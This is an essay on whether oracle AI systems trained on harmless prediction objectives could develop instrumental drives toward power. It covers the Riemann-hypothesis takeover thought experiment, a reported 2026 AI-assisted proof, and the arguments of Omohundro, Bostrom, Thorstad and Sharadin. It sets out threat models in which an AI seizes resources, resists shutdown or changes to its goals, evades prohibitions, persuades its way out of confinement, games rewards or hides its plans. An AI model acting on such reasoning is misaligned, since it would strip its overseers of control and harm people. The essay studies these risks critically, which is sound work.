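# Instrumental convergence in oracle AI: whether harmless objectives become dangerous with enough compute

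## Oracles, loss functions and goals

An oracle is an AI system intended only to produce answers or predictions for people to use. Examples include a weather model that predicts the chance of rain and a language model that only answers questions. For more than a decade, AI safety researchers have debated whether instrumental convergence, a danger they associate with more active systems, also applies to oracles. The worry is that survival, money, computing power and control would help a capable system reach almost any goal. Oracles seem exempt because predicting tomorrow's weather correctly does not appear to require power over anyone.

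Scale is the reason to doubt that a harmless objective keeps an oracle safe. Engineers train modern oracles by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well, without specifying how the system should compute them. With vastly more computing power, the same training might produce a system that forecasts well to serve some aim of its own, or one that helps its forecasts come true. How seriously to take that possibility depends on distinctions that ordinary language blurs, starting with the one between answering and acting.

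### Oracles, tools and agents

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and that people can reach only through text messages. Because this definition concerns only the system's physical situation, an oracle may or may not have goals.

An agent is a system that chooses actions for the results it expects them to have. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) brings this idea closer to a test. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a company starts giving a rain-forecasting system extra hardware after every storm warning. The warnings don't affect the rain. A system that only estimates rain would forecast as before, but one that steers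 towards having more hardware would forecast more storms once it could learn of the arrangement.

A system can be both an oracle and an agent, because "oracle" describes what the system outputs and "agent" describes why it outputs it. Software engineers use "agent" in another sense. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines an agent as a language model that can act in the world by calling other programs, such as a search engine or a supplier's ordering system. Developers can turn an oracle into this kind of agent in an afternoon, without retraining it, by adding the available actions to the list of things the model can write and having another program carry them out. From here on, "agent" means what Kenton and colleagues mean by it.

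The early case for oracles rested partly on how little people would have to agree on. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an AI that acted on its own, but all of them could accept the same, much shorter description of a safe oracle, which stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper also warns that an oracle could persuade people through text alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI, had played a boxed AI in five games against human gatekeepers who stood to earn ten dollars for keeping him in, and he talked his way out in three. Because Yudkowsky was trying to get out, the games are evidence that a box is weak against a player with that aim, but they don't show whether an oracle would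 have it.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it was a mistake to picture the AI as a prisoner in a box and offered Google Maps as the alternative. The program considers possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the user may ignore. Karnofsky called such software a tool. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the calculation for a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect tricks in how it displayed its results. Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles because the oracles in the literature seemed to be confined agents.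 On the broader definition used here, a tool is an oracle that is not an agent.

Yudkowsky replied that the display step hides most of the difficulty. A route on a map is easy to show, but a plan to cure a disease may be too large to show in full, so the program has to select what to tell people and its programmers have to decide what makes one explanation better than another. If they score explanations by the outcome that follows, a false statement that leads the user to do the useful thing scores higher than a true one that doesn't. If they score the user's happiness, persuading the user to take drugs would score well. Yudkowsky also doubted that giving advice was the natural state of software, since a car's stability control acts without the driver's permission.

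Karnofsky's argument is sound where programmers can separate the scoring from the display and nothing selects the display for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky's objection applies where something does. Both had in mind a program with a scoring function written by people. The strongest question-answering systems of 2026 are instead trained networks, which contain no line of code where an engineer could find the step that compares actions or confirm that it is missing.

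### What a loss function measures

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. After "So long and thanks for", in an example from *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, a model gives 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training uses text in which the next word is already known. A formula called the loss function turns the model's probability for that word into a penalty:

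loss = −ln(probability given to the word that came next)

If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1. The computer averages these penalties over a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) would alter the average, and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Llama 3.1 405B, which Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

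The penalty is attractive for building oracles because it discourages overconfidence. Suppose that in some context "all" comes next 80 per cent of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 0.8, and leaves 0.2 for the single alternative, has an average penalty of 0.50. A model that gives it 0.99 has a slightly lower penalty when "all" appears but a penalty of 4.61 when the other word does, for an average of 0.93. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, and matching them seems a very harmless objective.

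The loss depends only on a model's outputs, so two models that give the same probabilities receive the same loss, even if they compute them differently. A model might complete "The square root of 4 is" by recalling the sentence or by calculating the root, and both methods would receive the same loss on that sentence. Their outputs would differ only for numbers that the training text never covered. Similarly, if a model contained a goal that didn't affect its probabilities on the training text, the goal wouldn't affect its loss either.

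Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build this gap into their mathematics. They propose an oracle, the Scientist AI, designed to estimate how probable statements are without having any stake in the results. To argue that training would produce a safe one, they sort all possible predictors into bands of similar loss and ask what share of each band would be dangerous if someone deployed it behind a filter for harmful answers. Their central result is an inequality:

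probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, counted among randomly initialised predictors, and C is the factor by which training could enlarge that share. The inequality is reassuring only if C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C stays modest because nothing in the training rewards such errors. These premises about networks and training need their own evidence, which a low loss does not provide.

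### Three things called the objective

Much of the disagreement about oracles comes from the word "objective", which can mean three different things. Engineers use it for the loss function, because training reduces the loss. It can also mean the user's aim of getting a question answered, or a learned goal, which is an outcome that the trained system itself steers towards. A trained system may or may not have such a goal.

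Early language models could score well in training and still fail to do what a user asked. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It replied, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The reply is useless to the user, though it is quite a good guess at what might come next on a page of writing exercises. Training had worked, since it scored the model on prediction and produced a model that predicts. The odd reply also does not show that the model was steering towards anything.

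The statement that a system's objective is to predict the next word can mean two things. It is plainly true as a description of what the training software computes, but it is a guess about what the finished network pursues. There are at least two rival guesses. The network may pursue something else that correlated with good prediction during training, or it may pursue nothing and merely produce probabilities. Arguments that a harmless objective becomes dangerous usually move from the training score to a learned goal, and that step deserves most of the scrutiny.

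Text written by people adds a complication because it is full of goals. A good predictor of a swindler's letters has to anticipate the swindle. Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting what agents do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes, and a system can do a great deal of honest prediction without being such an agent. They also think that ordinary language models blur this distinction, since a model that learns to continue human writing may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. They propose relabeling the data. The Scientist AI would learn from the record that a certain author wrote "X is true", rather than learn to continue that sentence, and would separately estimate whether X is true.

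### Three ways to train an oracle

How easily a learned goal could pay off in training depends on where the score comes from, and developers have three main sources.

In the simplest arrangement, the system predicts text recorded before training starts, so its guesses cannot change that text. In standard practice, the software also discards each guess and feeds the model the true next word, a procedure known as teacher forcing, so a guess does not affect the model's next input either. An output's only consequence is the penalty it receives. Bengio and colleagues want to preserve this feature throughout training, including when choosing which version of the system to keep. They call it consequence-invariance, meaning that no step may favour a predictor because of what happens in the world once people use it.

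Engineers can also score an oracle's prediction later, once the outcome is known. This changes little for arithmetic, because the answer does not depend on what the system writes. But if people read a forecast of a bank's collapse before the outcome is known, an alarming forecast can start a bank run that makes it come true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that scoring forecasts this way would create pressure to influence events. Their design would still let engineers record such outcomes, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

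Developers now train models on mathematics and other problems with checkable answers by letting the model write a long chain of reasoning and rewarding it when the final answer is correct. The model can't affect which answer is correct, but this training, unlike teacher forcing, strengthens early steps because they led to a correct answer. This is closer to choosing actions for their results than predicting a fixed text is, though it is still far from seeking power.

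The remaining source is people's ratings. Raters, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely. The score now depends on the answer's effect on the reader, and truth counts only so far as the reader notices and values it. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's sample comparisons, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie. The preferred answer includes the false claim that in the United States all processed foods that come in a bottle are called smoothies. The rejected answer is a plain yes. Bengio and colleagues see rewarding outputs for their effect on the people who judge them as one of the main ways training may create goals that nobody specified.

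Jurafsky and Martin list four stages in training a modern model. It is trained to predict web text, then to predict good responses to instructions, then on preferences, and finally on problems with checkable answers. The assistants most people use have been through all four stages. An argument that holds for a pure predictor of recorded text may therefore fail for such an assistant, and a fault found in the assistant is not necessarily evidence of a fault in the predictor.

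### Training compute and inference compute

Computing power is used both to train a model (training compute) and to run the finished model when it answers (inference compute).

More training compute normally goes into a bigger model and more training text. Jurafsky and Martin cite a rule of thumb that the best number of parameters and the best amount of text each grow as the square root of the compute, so a hundred times more compute calls for a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text. But the supply of text is finite. For a fixed body of data, "enough" training compute could mean enough to reach the best predictions that the data and the system's starting assumptions support. Bengio and colleagues define their target this way and note that it can still be mistaken, because more calculation can't make up for missing observations. We could also know that a system has reached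 the best predictions without knowing which of many possible mechanisms it uses to make them outside the training data.

Inference compute doesn't change the model's parameters. The system uses it to write out more intermediate steps or consider more candidate answers before choosing one. "Enough" could here mean enough to work through a problem that no quick response could solve, including the problem of which answer would have a certain effect, if the system can pose it. Whatever the model learns during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone stores it. Training and inference compute overlap in practice, since training on checkable problems consists largely of having the model generate long answers and then scoring them.

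In both cases, people supply the compute. Running on an enormous computer does not in itself give a system a tendency to seek a larger one. The dispute is over whether such a tendency would appear in a system that people intend only to answer or predict, and that they train on a loss with no reward for resources or control. As its training or inference compute grows without practical limit, would it come to choose its outputs for their effects in the world, and would those effects include gaining resources and control for itself?

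## The Riemann hypothesis thought experiment and the proof of 2026

AI researchers have long told a standard story in which a harmless request ends in disaster. Someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how often prime numbers occur. The problem is extremely hard and more computers would improve the machine's chances, so it turns the whole Earth into computers, killing everyone. The person wanted only a proof, which is a piece of text, so the machine could have been an oracle.

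In November 2026, an AI system working with a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, and no disaster followed. How reassuring this is depends on which parts of the thought experiment came true.

### The story and its versions

People usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, but the attribution is shaky. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, names Minsky only as a possible source and adds that his phrasing was slightly different. In the entry's version, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and exterminates humanity in the process. The entry cites section 5.2.6 of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) for a longer discussion. Bostrom brought the story to a wider audience in *Superintelligence*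 (2014). Williams (2026) retells Bostrom's version in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, where an AI agent responds to the request by converting the solar system to maximize its computing power.

The argument is the same whether the machine consumes a planet or a solar system. It does matter that Williams calls the machine an agent, because this assumes a point that an oracle's designers would dispute. In the LessWrong version, someone merely asks for a proof, and the story doesn't explain how that request became a goal.

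The LessWrong entry classes some variants as a "subgoal stomp", Yudkowsky's term for a means that displaces the end it was supposed to serve. The label fits only if the proof itself counts as a means, since building computers does serve the proof. The person wanted the proof as one part of a life they expected to go on living, but the machine pursued it as if nothing else mattered.

### Four conditions

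In the thought experiment, the machine treats the request as an outcome to bring about and works out that more computers would make that outcome more likely. It considers ways of getting them, finds that taking over the planet would work best, and has no reason to hold back. These steps depend on four conditions, and a small change to the story can make any of them fail.

1. The system chooses its outputs for their effects in the world. Suppose the machine is instead a simple program that lists every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a valid proof. It would run for ever on whatever computer its owner provided, and a faster computer would speed it up. But no step in the program compares a world with more computers to a world with fewer, so it never acts to get them.

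2. More resources always help its goal. Suppose the person asks for the tenth prime number. The answer is 29, and the machine has it long before it could order another chip. Or suppose the goal is to find a proof by Friday on the present computer and then stop. Computers that arrive on Saturday are worthless for that goal. The Riemann hypothesis suits the story because it resisted everyone for so long that no amount of computing looked certain to be enough.

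3. It treats getting them as an available action. A chess program searches many moves ahead for a way to win, but it never considers bribing its opponent, because its options are the legal moves. If the machine chooses only among lines of mathematics, then building a factory is not an option, however useful a factory would be. Locking the machine in a room is weaker protection, since it might still talk people into building the factory.

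4. Nothing else it values outweighs the harm. Replace the machine with a mathematician who has longed for a proof since childhood. The mathematician acts to get results, would benefit from more computers, and knows that people can buy or steal them. Nobody dies, because the mathematician cares more about other people than about the proof. A machine with similar priorities might ask for more computers and accept a refusal.

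A rough inequality shows how the conditions fit together. A system that compares outcomes would take the extra resources if

(q − p) × V > C + H

Let p be the system's chance of finding a proof with the computers it has, q its chance with the extra ones, and V how much it values the proof. C is how much the attempt would set back its own goal, including the risk that people notice and switch it off, and H is the weight it gives to harming people. If V is 1, p is 0.60, q is 0.99 and C is 0.05, the gain is 0.39, which is more than C, so a system that gives harm no weight goes ahead. If H is 0.5, C and H add up to 0.55, which is more than the gain, so the system doesn't make the attempt.

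But even with H at zero, the machine would also leave the planet alone if p were 0.95, because the gain would then be only 0.04. It would do the same if people were likely to stop it and C rose to 0.45. Its behaviour alone may therefore not show whether it cares about people, already has enough computers, or expects to lose.

### The proof of November 2026

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula that turns one complex number into another. The places where it equals zero determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood series of "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by the autumn of 2026 AI had already proved that no nontrivial zero is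 more than 3/8 away from this line.

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude had been asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis and had failed to resolve it, but had produced a lesser new result along the way. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work.

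On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalised version. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes it to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased Anthropic model. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's statement on how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge first had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

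The statement gives one example. The proof descends from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis for systems where polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times an expression vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked into imitating it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum that runs up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links.

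Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, runs for 41 days, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power the work used, though the amount was evidently no more than one company could supply.

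The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the argument. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a further check at the University of Waterloo, which covered all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

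The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written before the certification, objected that no human being could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. The point about understanding was fair. A day after the certification, Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it left unproved. But people could establish that the theorem was true without understanding the proof or trusting the system that wrote it. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an inert copy, so that any malicious code hidden in the files could not interfere. Most of the answers people want from an oracle, such as a forecast of a bank's collapse, cannot be checked this way.

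### Which conditions held

More computing power probably helped, up to a point. The August attempt had failed, and the autumn one drew on a company with enormous computing resources. But finding a proof is a goal that a system can complete. Once the checkers had accepted this proof, more computers could add almost nothing to anyone's confidence in it. More computing power would have kept helping only if the system had an open-ended goal, such as ever greater certainty.

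It is harder to say whether the model chose its outputs for their effects in the world. To produce millions of lines that a strict checker accepts, a system almost certainly has to try steps and keep the ones that work. It is then choosing steps for their results, but those results are inside the proof checker. A system can do this without aiming for a world in which the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, much as a chess program can play for checkmate without aiming for anything beyond the board.

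The published accounts do not describe whether the model could rent or request more machines, or whether it ever considered doing so. People at Anthropic had already assembled the computers, so it may never have had occasion to. In that case, its conduct is no evidence of how it would have weighed a proof against people's lives, because it never had to choose between them.

The event therefore tests a cruder claim than the one in the thought experiment. Some people took the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of danger in itself. Häggström quotes a 2024 remark by Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who later helped check the code, that an AI able to do it "is not one I'd want to meet". If this means that any system with that ability will seize the world's resources when asked for a proof, the event has shown it to be false. The claim that a system would do so when all four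 conditions hold remains untested, because nobody has shown that they all held in this case.

The failed attempt in August is in one respect the better test of the thought experiment, because Claude fell short of the same goal as the machine in the story. The machine lacks the computing power it needs, and Claude also lacked something, though perhaps not computing power. It returned a smaller result, recommended that a human check it, and stopped there. This is a single case, and the account comes from the company that built the model.

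### Good news or a warning

Snider (2026) argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that the proof is reassuring. Snider agrees with the pessimists that AI may soon make similar leaps in AI research, but denies that this should make anyone more pessimistic about the outcome. Snider considers it good luck that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the wider world. Some safety researchers had also predicted a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities would extend to new areas but its good behaviour would not, and Snider thinks this has not happened. Claude could have called the problem too hard or talked Alpöge into an easier one, and Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed. It could also have broken into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution, but it kept working until there was a proof.

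The finished proof is real evidence that the model did not shirk, at least on this task. It is much weaker evidence about the model's other behavior, because Snider infers good conduct from the absence of bad news and cites no record of what the model did during those weeks. Snider also expects that security measures would have stopped a break-in, and if so, the lack of incidents might be partly due to security. One commenter under the post asked how research differs from "broad real-world autonomy". A reader would need to know whether the model was confined to mathematics or merely happened to stay there to judge whether it could have acted to gain resources.

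Snider hopes that a system that can work through 175,000 files of Lean could do similar work in safety research. Another commenter replied that this helps only if a lasting solution exists and is not far harder to find than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Yudkowsky's reaction, which Mowshowitz reproduces, concerns the AI's ability and does not depend on the model having misbehaved. Yudkowsky wrote that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. The methods behind the proof, Yudkowsky argued, should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company revealing a million tons of uranium at 15 per cent enrichment, which is too weak for a bomb but comes from a process that might soon produce bomb-grade uranium. Since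 this reading treats the proof as an early warning, the lack of an immediate catastrophe does not count against it.

Häggström reads the proof in the same way, because he thinks mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research. The argument also rests partly on how much earlier the proof came than expected. A few days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when the hypothesis would be settled was 2035, and the previous month the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. One possible reply is that the problem was easier than people thought. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, accepted this but answered that much more efficient ways of building AI might also turn out to be easier than people think.

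The main reason for doubt, given by Williams, is that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The same models might struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the proof would be a poor guide to whether AI could take over anything. But this would not answer Häggström, whose concern is AI research, which is much closer to programming.

The warning about ability and the report of good behaviour can both be right. They conflict only if someone uses the good behaviour as a reason to discount the warning, and Mowshowitz heads a section of the post "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You". How reassuring the good behaviour is depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to reveal itself. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model would seize resources if it could get away with it. If such a model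 had only a 2 per cent chance of revealing itself during this project, 41 days without incident should lower the observer's estimate to 49.5 per cent, whereas an 80 per cent chance should lower it to about 17 per cent.

For this project, the lower figure seems more accurate. The model had a task it could finish, and people were providing the computers. Even a system that placed no value on human life would have had little to gain from taking more computers, and much to lose if anyone noticed. A more informative test would give a system a goal it could not reach with the computers it had and a real opportunity to get more without permission, then record what it did.

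The Association for Human Mathematics instead argued that programs able to investigate deep mathematical questions are now instruments of power, that a few AI companies hold this power, and that those companies urgently need democratic oversight. This objection requires none of the four conditions, because the people who run a company can acquire computers and influence even if their system has never sought either.

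## What the instrumental convergence thesis claims

In the Riemann story, the machine takes over the planet to find a proof. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine that wanted to make paperclips or count grains of sand would have similar reasons to take over, so people could predict part of a machine's behaviour without knowing its goal. Most of the dispute is over whether an agent will do what would help it achieve its goal, and how far it will go.

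### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals will behave harmfully unless people design them very carefully. He expected every sufficiently advanced system to have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess.

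The chess robot has a strong reason to rewrite its own software, because a faster algorithm would improve every game it played afterwards. If its programmers forbid this, it might build a second machine to run the forbidden calculations. The robot also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. The robot, which Omohundro compared to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", has no built-in concern for whom it hurts, so it would also take matter and energy from others.

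The robot would also protect its goal. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later page on Omohundro's site, allows for rare exceptions, such as a very poor system that agrees to promote a marketer's products for payment. Omohundro's simplest argument for self-protection, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), is that a system that wants to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off.

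Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that certain intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. A final goal is one that an agent values for its own sake. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People don't normally have a drive to file their tax returns, for example, but they file them because not filing would interfere with much else that they want.

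Bostrom listed five such means and allowed exceptions to each.

| Means | Why it would help | A possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal. | Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive. |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with the same goal will go on pursuing it. | An agent may adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. |
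| Better reasoning and knowledge | They lead to better decisions. | An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence. |
| Better technology | It turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values. | Developing it may cost more than it is worth. |
| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any physical project. | Competitors may already hold everything within reach. |

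The Riemann story depends mostly on acquiring resources. Bostrom gave two reasons why a very capable agent might keep acquiring them even after it had enough. One is that expansion could require very few resources. An agent that could build a self-copying spacecraft would need to launch only one, and the copies would carry out the rest of the expansion.

Even an agent with a small goal can also keep seeking more certainty that it has met the goal. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check its work. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that all 32 are good, and each round of checks removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first round adds 0.9 percentage points of confidence, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. Because the gain never reaches zero, the agent would go on for ever if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside.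 But if each round harmed its goal as much as losing 0.05 percentage points of confidence would, it would stop after two. Bostrom included this condition, saying that the agent's acquisition could be unlimited if it had no relevant cost.

The argument also assumes that a highly intelligent agent could want something as pointless as counting sand. Bostrom supports this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name compares intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, on which a point can lie anywhere. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful for foolish ends as well as wise ones. If he is right, we can't assume that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too wise to do it for paperclips. *The Evolutionary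 Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That may be a good reason to think such machines are unlikely, but the orthogonality thesis claims only that they are possible.

### Three claims of rising strength

Bostrom moves from claims about what would help an agent to claims about what it will probably do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates these claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks the argument for AI catastrophe needs.

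- **Goal Realization:** Several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

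Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is about one goal at a time, but an agent may have many goals and may refuse to sacrifice the others for one. Inferring Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization therefore requires an argument about everything the agent values.

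Thorstad pursues money modestly, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. Few people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, which most people would find unappealing even if they could have it. An agent can therefore fit Goal Pursuit without threatening anyone. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a further argument about how much power the agent would seek and what it would do to other people to get it. Similarly, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usefulness of self-preservation does not show, without much stronger premises, that people would face catastrophic difficulty in switching AI systems off.

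Some philosophers who take the danger seriously accept much of this. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their paper on how humanity might survive AI, are sympathetic to the point that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to seek our extinction. They suggest strengthening the argument with assumptions about the AI's circumstances. For example, if people kept destroying AIs, replacing them and taking the products of their labour, an AI's desire to survive would be more likely to end in catastrophe. The strengthened argument may be right, but it no longer covers almost any agent in almost any situation.

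A more direct reply is that Thorstad refuses to rob the bank only because he has scruples. An agent whose only goal was to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible would have no sense of fairness to stop it. Bostrom concluded that such an agent might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits, but would change its behaviour at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying them.

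*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, where an agent always chooses the plan with the greatest total value and can use resources from one region in another. Suppose the agent places no value on what happens in the region where people live. If taking that region's resources yields at least as many resources as it uses and allows any improvement elsewhere, every best plan involves taking them. An agent that cares a little about the region will still take them if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

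The agent could take the Earth's energy as well as the far larger supply in space, so the supply in space wouldn't protect the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent with no preferences about people would leave them alone only if stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded.

The reply about scruples therefore works for an agent that maximises something, keeps gaining from more resources, and gives people little or no weight, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such an agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model doesn't imply that powerful AI is necessarily dangerous. One way they discuss to avoid the danger is to build tools with too little autonomy and scope for the problem to arise, which is much the same hope as the one behind oracles.

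An AI with several goals might still be dangerous if they were the wrong goals. According to what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment, people will soon deploy many AI agents whose goals differ from what people want, and such agents would probably disempower humanity. He replies that this would require very strong misalignment. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that progress on it outweighed the loss.

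Training can produce the wrong goals. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, then in a new setting collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad considers these agents too simple to tell us much about systems that have learned from nearly all of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

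The answer shows that GPT-4o could recognise a monstrous plan, but it is weak evidence of what a powerful system would do. A system that intended to disempower humanity could give the same answer because, as Thorstad acknowledges, it would be unlikely to reveal its plans. He is more convincing when he says that a bucket and some keys don't establish misalignment on a catastrophic scale. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an experimental paper, similarly takes the view that the philosophical criticisms don't remove the safety concern but do change what researchers have to show about actual systems.

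### What it means to promote a goal

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. As Sharadin reconstructs it, an agent has a reason to do whatever "promotes" one of its goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire them. Sharadin grants that this sounds right, but wants to know what "promotes" means before accepting such an alarming conclusion. The philosophical literature explains the term in two main ways.

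On the probability-based account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. The right baseline is hard to find. Artie, for example, is an academic who wants tenure. Publishing regularly would give him a 95 per cent chance, publishing sporadically 75 per cent, and publishing nothing 0.1 per cent. Because Artie will probably publish regularly, his overall chance before he decides is about 91 per cent. If that is the baseline, publishing sporadically does not promote his goal, even though it gives him a far better chance than publishing nothing.

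Sharadin's solution is always to compare an action with a particular alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure when the alternative is not publishing at all, but not when the alternative is publishing regularly. Such comparisons can make a reason sound more sinister than it is. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This is no reason to fear Brett unless those are his only options.

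The same problem arises with resources. For almost any goal, acquiring an extreme amount is better than acquiring none, but an agent will seldom have to choose between those two, and Sharadin points out that giving every agent a basic income would prevent that choice from arising. A reason to acquire an extreme amount rather than a moderate one would be dangerous, but many goals give an agent no such reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

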